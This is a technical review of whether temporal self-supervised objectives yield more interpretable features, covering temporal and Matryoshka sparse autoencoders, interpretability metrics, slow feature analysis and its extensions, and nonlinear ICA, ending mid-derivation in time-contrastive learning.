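# Do Temporal Self-Supervised Objectives Produce More Interpretable Features?

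## What a temporal objective is and how interpretability is measured

A neural network encodes what it has learned about its input in long lists of numbers. A latent feature is a single coordinate of such a list, or a direction that combines several coordinates. People can name some latent features but cannot make sense of others. The question is whether features become easier to understand when the training objective uses time, for instance by requiring them to change slowly, to match across neighbouring moments, or to predict what comes next.

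When a language model processes an exam question about genetics, one feature might stay active from the first word to the last, so that it means roughly "this passage is about genetics". Another might switch on at a capitalised word and off again at the next word. Both are easy to name, but only the genetics feature helps much in understanding how the model represents the subject of the text. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard tools for extracting features from language models return too many features like the capital-letter one. They blame a training goal that ignores the order of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes in sequence.

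A temporal objective is a training goal that needs no human labels and uses the order or closeness of data in time. For text, "time" means position in the sequence. A static objective treats each image or sample as unrelated to those before and after it. A token-level objective applies at each token position separately. A typical one is to reconstruct the activation at one token (the list of numbers the model computes there) without reference to the neighbouring tokens. Shuffling the training samples distinguishes these objectives, because it changes a temporal loss but not a static or token-level one.

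### Training the model or training the dictionary

Language models are hard to fit into this scheme because practically all of them have already had temporal training. Next-token prediction uses order and needs no labels, so it is a temporal objective, and there is no ordinary static version of a language model to compare against. The tools used to interpret these models, however, usually treat each token's activation as a separate sample. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) equates this with assuming that concepts are independent over time. Each activation still carries context, since the model computed it from all the preceding tokens, but nothing encourages the tool to give two neighbouring tokens the same features.

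A temporal objective can be applied in two places. A developer can train the model itself with one, which changes what the network computes. Or a researcher can train a second, much smaller network, a dictionary of features, on a finished model's activations, with a temporal term in the dictionary's loss. This leaves the model's computation unchanged and affects only how it is divided into features.

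In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) train both standard and temporal dictionaries on two frozen models, DINOv2, which was trained on images, and VideoMAE, which was trained on video. If the temporal dictionary does better than the standard one on DINOv2, the structure it found was already present in a network that had never trained on video. If VideoMAE does better than DINOv2 under the same dictionary, its temporal training may be the reason, but the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. Evidence that a temporal dictionary helps is therefore not evidence that temporal model training helps, or vice versa.

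### Sparse autoencoders and the Matryoshka variant

Most of the dictionaries in question are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their motivation is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A single coordinate then responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is supposed to pull the concepts apart again. An encoder maps the activation $x$ to a long list of feature activations, and a decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild $x$:

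$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ while limiting how many features are active. The older method is a penalty $\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$ on the total activation. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest feature activations and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch, so a complicated token can use more than $K$ features and a simple one fewer. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, where $x$ has 2,304 coordinates. Each dictionary has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 20 are active per token.

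Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and optimising for it can make features less interpretable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen as the dictionary grows. A feature for punctuation marks may split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature. Or a feature for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once a specialised "Lily" feature exists, because activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two.

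Their remedy is to train nested dictionaries together. If $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of increasing sizes, the reconstruction loss becomes

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \big(W_{dec}^{0:m} f_{0:m}(x) + b_{dec}\big) \big\|_2^2$$

where $0{:}m$ means that only the first $m$ features take part. The first block has to reconstruct the input alone, with few features, which pushes it towards general concepts. Later features fill in the details. The price is slightly worse reconstruction.

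The Matryoshka loss has no temporal term, and general features need not change slowly. For example, "punctuation mark" is a general concept that turns on and off within every sentence. Bhalla and colleagues combine Matryoshka nesting with a temporal loss. They split the features into two blocks and train the first, which contains 20% of the features, to reconstruct the input on its own. They also apply an InfoNCE-type contrastive loss to that block, which makes its features more similar across adjacent tokens. The informative baseline for such a method is a Matryoshka SAE with the same split, because any gain over a plain SAE could come from the nesting.

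### Four meanings of "more interpretable"

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true factors behind it, such as an object's position, size and colour. Interpretability can then mean disentanglement, where each latent feature tracks only one factor. An identifiability result is a proof that a method must recover the factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The usual measure of disentanglement is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* (2020) defines it as the average correlation between learned features and true factors, under the one-to-one matching that makes this average highest. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt et al., 2020) uses rank correlation, so a feature that always rises with its factor gets the maximum score even if the relationship is nonlinear.

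The DCI scores work through a probe, a simple predictor that someone trains on the features to see what information they carry. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. The probe predicts each of the $K$ true factors, and one records how much each feature contributes to each prediction. For feature $i$ the disentanglement score is

$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i)$$

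where $P_i$ is the distribution of the feature's importance over the factors and $H_K$ is its entropy, with logarithms to base $K$. A feature that matters for one factor only gets 1, and a feature that matters equally for all of them gets 0. Completeness (C) runs the other way and is high when a single feature suffices for each factor. Informativeness (I) is how well the probe predicts.

These measures can give very different scores for the same features. Suppose two independent factors $a$ and $b$ have equal variance, and the network has learned the features $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. A linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, because adding and subtracting the features undoes the mixing, so informativeness is 1. Disentanglement is 0, but the MCC is about 0.71, which looks fairly good even though neither feature tracks a single factor.

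More seriously, the measures can give poor encoders high scores. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance. When the true factors were correlated with one another, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that had not separated them. The DCI disentanglement score stayed perfect even when nine of ten factors were missing. Both measures are also unreliable when there are more features than factors, which is how an SAE is designed.

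Agreement with human judgement can be measured without a list of true factors. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which people look at pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. The network's choice is the picture left out of the pair whose representations have the highest cosine similarity. The score is the share of triplets on which network and person agree. Guessing gives one in three, and the ceiling is about 67% because people disagree among themselves. Across many vision models, the training objective made a large difference to this score and the architecture almost none, which is a reason to expect the measure to detect any effect of changing the objective.

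Alignment with human similarity judgments is a measure of the whole representation. Rotating the coordinate axes leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so a network could match people as closely as possible even if none of its individual coordinates meant anything. A network can also have dimensions that are easy to name but differ from the ones people use. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, had an image classifier do the odd-one-out task and extracted 70 dimensions that account for its choices, compared with 68 for people. Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, but they leaned towards visual properties such as "round" or "green", while the human ones were mostly about what kind of thing an object is.

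Many people in the SAE literature use "interpretability" to mean the readability of single features. For language, the standard measure is the autointerp score, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include in their benchmark suite *SAEBench*. A language model reads text that activates a feature and describes the feature. Using only that description, it then predicts which passages in a new set activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.

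*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) defines a monosemanticity score for image features. The score averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of the feature's activations on the two images, so it is high when the images that strongly activate a feature resemble each other. The similarity comes from a separate vision network, and the choice of network matters. In a user study, people shown the top images of two features picked the higher-scoring feature as more focused in 79% of cases. Their choices matched the score in 56% of cases when the two scores were nearly equal and 94% when they were far apart.

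Usefulness, the most practical of the four, can be tested by sparse probing or by steering. Sparse probing picks the $k$ features that differ most between, say, positive and negative reviews and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ means that a single feature carries the concept, whereas a probe on all the features shows only that the information is present somewhere. Steering tests whether a feature has the expected effect on behaviour by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations and examining the text the model generates. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate that text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and takes the harmonic mean, so fluent text without the concept scores zero.

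Steadiness over time doesn't belong on this list, because a temporal objective optimises for it more or less directly. Papers on temporal methods often report temporal coherence, for example the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and in the next. That is a fair check that the training worked, but it is not evidence of interpretability, since a feature that never changes is perfectly steady and carries no information.

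### Why a gain on one measure need not carry over

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also more useful for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by autointerp score and by steering score. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but the correlation disappeared among those with 500 or more active features per token. It also disappeared when they selected the features that steer best.

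The temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues also shows that features can be more useful without scoring higher on autointerp. On Gemma-2-2B its autointerp score is 0.83, identical to both baselines, and on the smaller Pythia-160M it is slightly lower than theirs (0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85). Yet its features do better at probing for subject matter, and on Gemma-2-2B they also steer better. A description like "fires on capitalised words" does very well on autointerp because it predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly. The score doesn't measure whether a feature is worth knowing about, so it can stay the same when genetics features replace capital-letter features.

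An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions with realistically uneven frequencies. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The ranking of SAEs can also depend on the measure. In the synthetic tests of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs recover the true features best, while another architecture has the best reconstruction.

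Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). They conclude that the standard scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but one of their baselines still has a lot of room to learn, because each decoder direction can move in a space of 2,304 dimensions until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8.

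Interpretability scores also vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that should be trusted. It was 0.016 for autointerp and 0.035 for the original SAEBench version of sparse probing with one feature. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, lowered the threshold to 0.004. These thresholds account only for randomness in scoring. When Chanin retrained closely related Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, a different SAE came first each time on several of the scores. A temporal SAE that beats its baseline by 0.02 or 0.03 in a single training run may therefore do so only because of the seed.

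## Slow feature analysis

The pixels of a video change whenever anything moves, while the things a viewer would mention, such as which object is in view or where the camera is, often stay the same for seconds. Slow feature analysis (SFA; Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) searches for the functions of the input that change least over time, in the hope that they track these more stable properties. SFA is a way of training a model rather than interpreting one that is already trained. It is simple enough that one can calculate which features it will find, at least in idealised cases.

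### The constraints and what they prevent

SFA starts from an input signal $x(t)$ with several components and a set of allowed functions. It looks for functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ minimise

$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot y_j^{\,2} \rangle_t$$

where the dot is the time derivative and the brackets are an average over time. A low slowness value $\Delta$ means a slow feature. The outputs must also satisfy

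$$\langle y_j \rangle_t = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle_t = 1, \qquad \langle y_i\, y_j \rangle_t = 0 \;\text{ for all } i<j.$$

Without the second condition, unit variance, multiplying any output by a number close to zero would make it slower, and the best solution would be a constant. The zero-mean condition rules out the constant $y=1$, which never changes but still has $\langle y^2\rangle = 1$. Without decorrelation, the best second function would be a copy of the first. Each function has to be uncorrelated only with the slower ones before it, so the features come out in order, slowest first.

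Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2019), in *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, show what happens without these conditions by training a linear model to extract six slow features from a 500-dimensional signal made up of 100 cosines. With no constraints, all six outputs collapsed to a slightly noisy constant. With only the unit variance constraint, the model extracted nearly the same slowest signal several times. It found six different features only when the outputs also had to be decorrelated.

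SFA also requires each $g_j$ to depend on the input at a single moment, so it can't produce a slow output by averaging over the past. A slow output has to reflect something in the input that changes slowly. Time matters only during training. Afterwards, a single image is enough to compute every feature, so SFA features can be compared directly with those of a model trained on still images.

For data that come in frames, the derivative becomes a difference between neighbouring frames. With unit variance, the slowness value is then

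$$\langle (y_{t+1}-y_t)^2 \rangle_t = 2 - 2\,\langle y_{t+1}\,y_t \rangle_t ,$$

so minimising it is the same as maximising the correlation between one frame and the next, as Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis*. For SFA, slowness and temporal coherence are therefore the same thing.

### Expansion, whitening and the slowest directions

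The algorithm begins with a nonlinear expansion, which replaces the input components with a longer list of functions of them. These functions are usually the components themselves, their squares and their pairwise products. Two inputs $a$ and $b$ become five signals: $a$, $b$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $ab$. Any quadratic function of the input is a weighted sum of these signals plus a constant, so the nonlinear problem becomes linear.

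The algorithm next whitens the expanded signals. It subtracts their means, then rotates and rescales them until every unit-length direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Any set of perpendicular unit-length directions then satisfies the constraints. Finally, the algorithm computes the covariance matrix of the time derivatives and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the derivative varies least. The eigenvalues are the slowness values. The procedure has no local optima, and it always finds the slowest features that the chosen set of functions allows.

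The computation required grows quickly with the size of the input. Schüler and colleagues calculate that a quadratic expansion of greyscale images of 180 by 90 pixels has more than 131 million dimensions. Applications to images therefore usually stack several small SFA steps, each covering only part of the image or of the previous layer's output.

The last step uses temporal information, which a static method lacks. Suppose the whitened data contain the mixtures from the earlier example, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are again independent factors with equal variance. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which is now the same in all directions, so it cannot distinguish $a$ and $b$ from the mixtures. Each mixture has the slowness value $(\Delta_a+\Delta_b)/2$. If $a$ is slower than $b$, this value is larger than $\Delta_a$, so the slowest direction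 is $a$ alone, and the next is $b$. Linear SFA therefore recovers one factor per feature from a linear mixture of independent factors with different speeds. If the speeds are equal, it cannot separate the factors, because every mixture is as slow as they are.

### Two cosines

Nonlinear functions make the problem harder, even in a very small example. Let the sources be

$$s_1 = \sqrt2\,\cos t, \qquad s_2 = \sqrt2\,\cos 3t ,$$

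where the factor $\sqrt2$ gives them unit variance, and allow all quadratic functions. Since $\frac{d}{dt}\cos nt = -n \sin nt$, the signal $\sqrt2\cos nt$ has slowness value $n^2$. The first source has the value 1 and the second has 9.

Squaring the first source gives $s_1^2 = 1 + \cos 2t$. Once the constant is gone and the variance is back to 1, this is $\sqrt2\cos 2t$, with slowness value 4. The product of the sources is $s_1 s_2 = \cos 2t + \cos 4t$, which contributes a new signal, $\cos 4t$. The square of the second source contributes $\cos 6t$. These five cosines are uncorrelated with one another, so they are the SFA features:

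| Order | Feature | Computed from | Slowness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt2\cos t$ | $s_1$ | 1 |
| 2 | $\sqrt2\cos 2t$ | $s_1^2$ | 4 |
| 3 | $\sqrt2\cos 3t$ | $s_2$ | 9 |
| 4 | $\sqrt2\cos 4t$ | $s_1 s_2$ and $s_1^2$ | 16 |
| 5 | $\sqrt2\cos 6t$ | $s_2^2$ | 36 |

The second feature is a harmonic of the first source and does not depend on the second source. Keeping two features because there are two sources therefore captures the first source twice and misses the second. The MCC is then 0.5, since the first source matches perfectly and the second is uncorrelated with both features. Keeping all five features raises the MCC to 1, because the matching uses only the two that recover the sources and ignores the other three. One of those three, the fourth feature, depends on both sources, which disentanglement is supposed to rule out.

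### How xSFA removes the harmonics

Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) show in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* that the same pattern holds in general. They assume that the input is an invertible mixture of statistically independent sources and that SFA may use any reasonably smooth function. Whatever one can compute from the sources one can then also compute from the mixture, so SFA finds the same outputs however the sources are mixed.

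Their main theorem shows that every SFA feature is a product of harmonics, one from each source. A source's harmonics are functions of that source alone, ordered from slow to fast. The feature's slowness value is the sum of the slowness values of its harmonics. The first harmonic of each source is a constant, so some features depend on only one source. The first non-constant harmonic either always rises or always falls as its source increases, and for a Gaussian source it is the source itself.

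The list therefore contains all the true factors, each distorted at most by a monotonic function, but it is difficult to tell which features they are because each source also produces harmonics, which are further functions of that source. The slowness values of the harmonics grow as 1, 2, 3 and so on for a Gaussian source, and as 1, 4, 9 and so on for a uniformly distributed one. If two Gaussian sources have slowness values that differ by a factor of 20, nearly twenty functions of the slower source come before the other source in the list.

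The remedy of Sprekeler and colleagues, which they call xSFA, uses the fact that the very first feature is reliable. It is always the first harmonic of the slowest source. Once that source is known, so are all its nonlinear functions, and one can remove them:

1. Expand the mixture and run SFA. Keep the slowest output as the estimate of the first source.
2. Compute polynomials of this estimate, and subtract from every expanded signal the part that correlates with them.
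3. Run SFA on what is left. The slowest remaining signal is the estimate of the second source.
4. Remove all polynomials of both estimates, including their products, and continue with the third source.

In the example with the two cosines, removing $s_1$ and $s_1^2$ eliminates $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$, leaving $\cos 3t$, $\cos 4t$ and $\cos 6t$. The slowest of these is $\cos 3t$, the second source. But the removal has to stop at quadratic functions. The two cosines are uncorrelated but not independent, since $\cos 3t = 4\cos^3 t - 3\cos t$, so removing cubic functions of the first source would also remove the second. The theory assumes independent sources because otherwise a true factor can look just like a harmonic of another.

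Sprekeler and colleagues tested xSFA on pairs of music recordings that they had mixed along a spiral. One set contained 14 excerpts from Bartók string quartets, the other 20 excerpts from music of various genres. Given enough training data, xSFA recovered both recordings with a correlation above 0.9 in more than 90% of pairs. Its forerunner, described in *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* (Blaschke, Zito and Wiskott, 2007), did so for about 70% of pairs in its own tests. Results were weaker with more sources, and xSFA typically recovered only four of six mixed artificial signals with a correlation above 0.9. It recovered the faster signals less accurately, probably because errors from each removal step carry over to later ones.

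xSFA still has trouble with sources of similar speed, because it can only tell them apart if it estimates their slowness values precisely enough. The smallest relative difference it can detect is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of effectively independent stretches of data. The most similar string quartets differed in slowness by about 5%, so the algorithm needed about 400 such stretches, or about 4,000 samples. With less data, SFA is likely to return an arbitrary mixture of the two sources.

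So slowness alone orders features by timescale. Only the first feature is guaranteed to track a single factor, and only if the factors are independent, the set of functions is rich enough, and there is a clear gap in speed. The ordering also doesn't match what a person would find important. In a video, the slowest factor may well be the lighting or the background.

### Slowness as a prior on hidden variables

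Turner and Sahani (2007) also derived SFA from a probabilistic model, which makes the missing guarantee easier to understand. In this model, the observations $x_t$ are linear combinations of hidden variables $z_t$, plus noise. Each hidden variable follows an autoregressive process, in which the next value is $\lambda_i$ times the current one plus noise, so a $\lambda_i$ closer to 1 makes the variable slower. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives linear SFA as the observation noise goes to zero.

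Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, drop the assumption of linearity. Their prior is a random walk, in which $z_t$ is $z_{t-1}$ plus Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. An encoder $g$ maps each observation to a Gaussian guess about $z_t$, centred on $g(x_t)$ and also of fixed width. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, which penalises the distance between the encoder's guess and the prior's prediction from the previous step. For two Gaussians of equal width, this distance is half the squared difference of their means, so the bound becomes

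$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t \mid z_t)\big] \;-\; \tfrac12 \sum_t \big\| g(x_t) - g(x_{t-1}) \big\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the input, and the second is the slowness objective. Schüler and Wiskott argue that the first term serves the same purpose as the constraints. If there are fewer hidden variables than inputs, storing the same information twice is wasteful, which discourages correlated features. And since the decoder receives $g(x_t)$ with noise added, features that shrink towards zero are lost in the noise. They acknowledge that the correspondence is only loose.

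The formula shows why the slowness penalty can't single out individual factors. If the hidden variables are rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the distances between successive points and the reconstruction stay the same. The objective therefore has the same value for clean factors as for a rotated mixture of them. Turner and Sahani's model removes this ambiguity by giving each variable its own $\lambda_i$, but only to the extent that the speeds differ.

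A different prior can favour some equally slow features over others. *Autoencoding slow representations for semi-supervised data-efficient regression* (Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki, 2023) compares its own Brownian-motion prior with that of SlowVAE (Klindt and colleagues). The Brownian prior requires only that moments close in time have similar representations. SlowVAE's prior assumes that only a few factors change at each step. This sparseness, rather than the small size of the changes, favours features that line up with single factors.

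### Complex cells and place cells

The claim that slow features are meaningful rests largely on simulations in which SFA produced features like those of neurons in animals. Wiskott and Sejnowski began by training a hierarchical network on one-dimensional objects. The same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size, rotation, contrast or, less well, illumination, depending only on which of these varied in the training sequences. It generalised to new objects after training on only a few, but its performance dropped when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

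In *Applying slow feature analysis to image sequences yields a rich repertoire*, Berkes and Wiskott (2002) ran SFA on image sequences they made by applying various spatial transformations to natural images. Many of the resulting features resembled complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge of a particular orientation anywhere within a small region. Some also responded less to longer edges or preferred one direction of motion, as certain visual neurons do. A longer journal article followed in 2005.

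A quadratic function can vary slowly even when its inputs oscillate. As a striped pattern drifts past, two suitably placed linear filters produce $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the position of the stripes. Both outputs oscillate, but the sum of their squares is constant. The slow quadratic feature therefore roughly indicates that stripes of this orientation are present, which describes the scene better than either filter's output does. However, the features that emerge depend on the transformations, which the researchers chose.

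The hippocampus simulations in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) are more informative. A virtual rat moves through a room with textured walls. Its view spans 320 degrees and consists of 38,400 pixel values, but depends on only three quantities, the rat's two position coordinates and its head direction. The views pass through three layers of SFA and then a final sparse coding step.

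The network learned different features depending on how the rat moved. When the rat turned quickly relative to its running speed, the SFA outputs varied with position but not with head direction. The reverse happened when it ran fast and turned slowly. In a third version, the rat kept looking at one spot on the wall for a while as it moved around, and the full network learned to respond to the spot in view, as "spatial-view" cells in primates do.

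The first two conditions are close to a controlled test of the temporal objective. In both, the rat eventually covers all positions and head directions about evenly, so the two sets of images are nearly the same and differ mainly in order. A static objective would have learned nearly the same features from both. The comparison is good evidence that temporal order can determine which factor a network represents. The features therefore depend on how the rat moves as well as on the structure of the room. A more realistic rat keeps its head within 90 degrees of its direction of travel, and turns at the walls keep its rotation speed high. The slow-turning condition then requires leaving out the periods of fast turning.

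However, the outputs of the last SFA layer were spread over the whole room in regular rectangular grids, each with several peaks and troughs. This makes them different from place cells, which each fire in one part of a room and so can be named by pointing at a map. In the head-direction condition, all but the first two outputs had more than one preferred direction. The theorem about harmonics predicts this, because its features are cosines of position along each wall and products of these cosines across the room. Where two such patterns were almost equally slow, the simulation returned mixtures of them.

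Localised place cells and head-direction cells with a single peak appeared only after the sparse coding step. For this step, Franzius and colleagues mostly used independent component analysis, which here finds combinations of the SFA outputs that are usually close to zero but occasionally strongly active. The step is linear, so it can't add information that the SFA outputs lacked. In effect, slowness determined what the network represented (position and not head direction), and sparseness determined whether a person could read that off a single feature. Features that a person can name were only an indirect aim of this work, but for anyone who wants them, this separation of roles is the most useful result in the SFA literature.

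### Deep, steady and predictive versions

Stacked SFA trains one layer at a time, on the assumption that the slowest features of a whole image are combinations of slow features of its parts. Schüler and colleagues avoid this assumption by adding an approximate whitening step to the end of an ordinary neural network. The outputs then always nearly satisfy the constraints, so gradient descent can train all layers together for a single slowness objective. On distorted cosine signals, this lowered the average slowness value of a three-layer quadratic network to less than a quarter of the value from layer-by-layer training. For a network with a standard activation function, the value was lower by a factor of about 200. The features are slower, but the objective is the same, so the harmonics and mixtures described above remain.

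Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Slow and steady feature analysis*, change the objective. Strict slowness pushes a network to ignore movement. They add the requirement that features keep changing in the same way: for three successive frames $a$, $b$ and $c$ with representations $z(a)$, $z(b)$ and $z(c)$,

$$z(b) - z(a) \approx z(c) - z(b).$$

A person walking across the picture should then trace a roughly straight path through feature space, so the representation can retain the person's pose. Jayaraman and Grauman added this straight-path constraint as an extra loss while training image classifiers on few labels. Accuracy on a set of 25 toys was 42.8%, compared with 39.2% for the better of two methods that used only slowness and 24.6% without any video. On ten human actions, the corresponding figures were 21.0%, 19.3% and 15.3%. These results show that the features became more useful for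 classification, but not whether individual features became easier to name.

Slowness is also closely related to prediction. In reinforcement learning, the successor representation describes each state of an environment by how often an agent starting there can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the representation is

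$$M = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k P^k .$$

An eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is also an eigenvector of $M$, with eigenvalue $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, apply SFA to an agent's path through such an environment, with a separate input for each state, and prove that its solutions correspond to these eigenvectors. Intuitively, a quantity that barely changes from one step to the next also helps predict where the agent will be many steps later. The eigenvectors are grid-like patterns over the whole environment, much like the SFA outputs in the rat simulation, so replacing slowness with long-range prediction as the objective does not by itself produce features that represent single places.

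## When change over time makes hidden factors recoverable

Slow feature analysis (SFA) separates independent factors only if they change at different speeds. Research on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) studies more generally what data must contain for any method to recover the factors behind them. The hidden factors, called sources, are $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ and are assumed to be independent of one another. An unknown smooth, invertible function $f$ turns them into the observed data $x = f(s)$, and the task is to recover the sources from $x$ alone. Like SFA, the methods below train the model itself rather than fitting a dictionary to a model that is already trained.

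### Why static data leave the factors open

If $f$ is linear, independence is enough to find the sources in static data, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. If $f$ can be any smooth invertible function, independence hardly narrows down the answer. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recall a result that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999: for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, some function of both is independent of $x_1$. One such function is

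$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

the rank of $x_2$ among the values that occur together with this $x_1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so $g$ carries no information about $x_1$. Yet $x_1$ and $g$ together determine $x_2$. By this standard, the brightness of a single pixel would count as an independent factor of an image, which is absurd.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this for disentanglement. For two or more independent factors $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $\phi$ for which $\phi(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $\phi(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. One way to build such a function is to reshape each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and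 undo the reshaping.

Suppose each image contains a square, and the hidden factors are its horizontal and vertical positions. A second model could use two mixtures of these positions as its factors, unmix them in its decoder, and generate the same images with the same probabilities. A network that disentangles the first model's factors would then leave the second model's factors entangled, and we couldn't tell which model is right from any number of images.

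The theorem covers arbitrary data. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, real data may have more structure, and a training method may happen to favour the factors that a person would choose. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few noisy numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used six static objectives, each at six penalty strengths, on seven datasets with 50 random seeds. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

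Some of these runs disentangled the factors, but there was no reliable way to identify those runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one dataset and measure did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure, but in only 54.9% of trials when both changed.

### Two sources and a rotation

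The earlier mixtures $u = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt2$ rotate two sources by 45 degrees. If $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then so are $u$ and $v$ at any single moment, so no static objective can distinguish the two pairs.

Now suppose the correlation between one moment and the next is 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. The covariance between $u$ now and $v$ one step earlier is

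$$\langle u_t\, v_{t-1} \rangle = \tfrac12\big(\langle a_t a_{t-1}\rangle - \langle b_t b_{t-1}\rangle\big) = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4,$$

because the terms that contain both sources average to zero. For the true sources, this lagged covariance is 0. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, its size is $0.4\,|\sin 2\theta|$, which vanishes only at multiples of 90 degrees. There the axes are the true ones, perhaps swapped or with a sign reversed. Requiring a lagged covariance of zero therefore finds the sources.

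If both autocorrelations are 0.9, their difference is zero and every rotation passes the test. A longer lag helps if the autocorrelations differ at that lag. But if two Gaussian sources have the same autocorrelation at every lag, the rotated series has the same statistics as the original, and no method can tell the two series apart. Recovering such sources requires some other kind of temporal structure.

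### Telling segments of time apart

One possibility is that the distribution of each source changes over time. A brain rhythm, for instance, may be strong for ten seconds and weak for the next ten. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, divide a recording into segments and assume that source $i$ has the following density in segment $\tau$:

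$$\log p_\tau(s_i) = \lambda_i(\tau)\, q(s_i) - \log Z_i(\tau).$$

With $q(s) = -s^2/2$, this is a Gaussian source with variance $1/\lambda_i(\tau)$.

The training task in time-contrastive learning (TCL) is to guess which segment a single data point came from. A network computes features $h(x)$, and a linear classifier uses them to predict the segment. Given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and segments of equal length, the classifier's output for segment $\tau$ relative to the first segment is

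$$w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x) = \sum_i \big[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big]\, q(s_i) + c_\tau .$$

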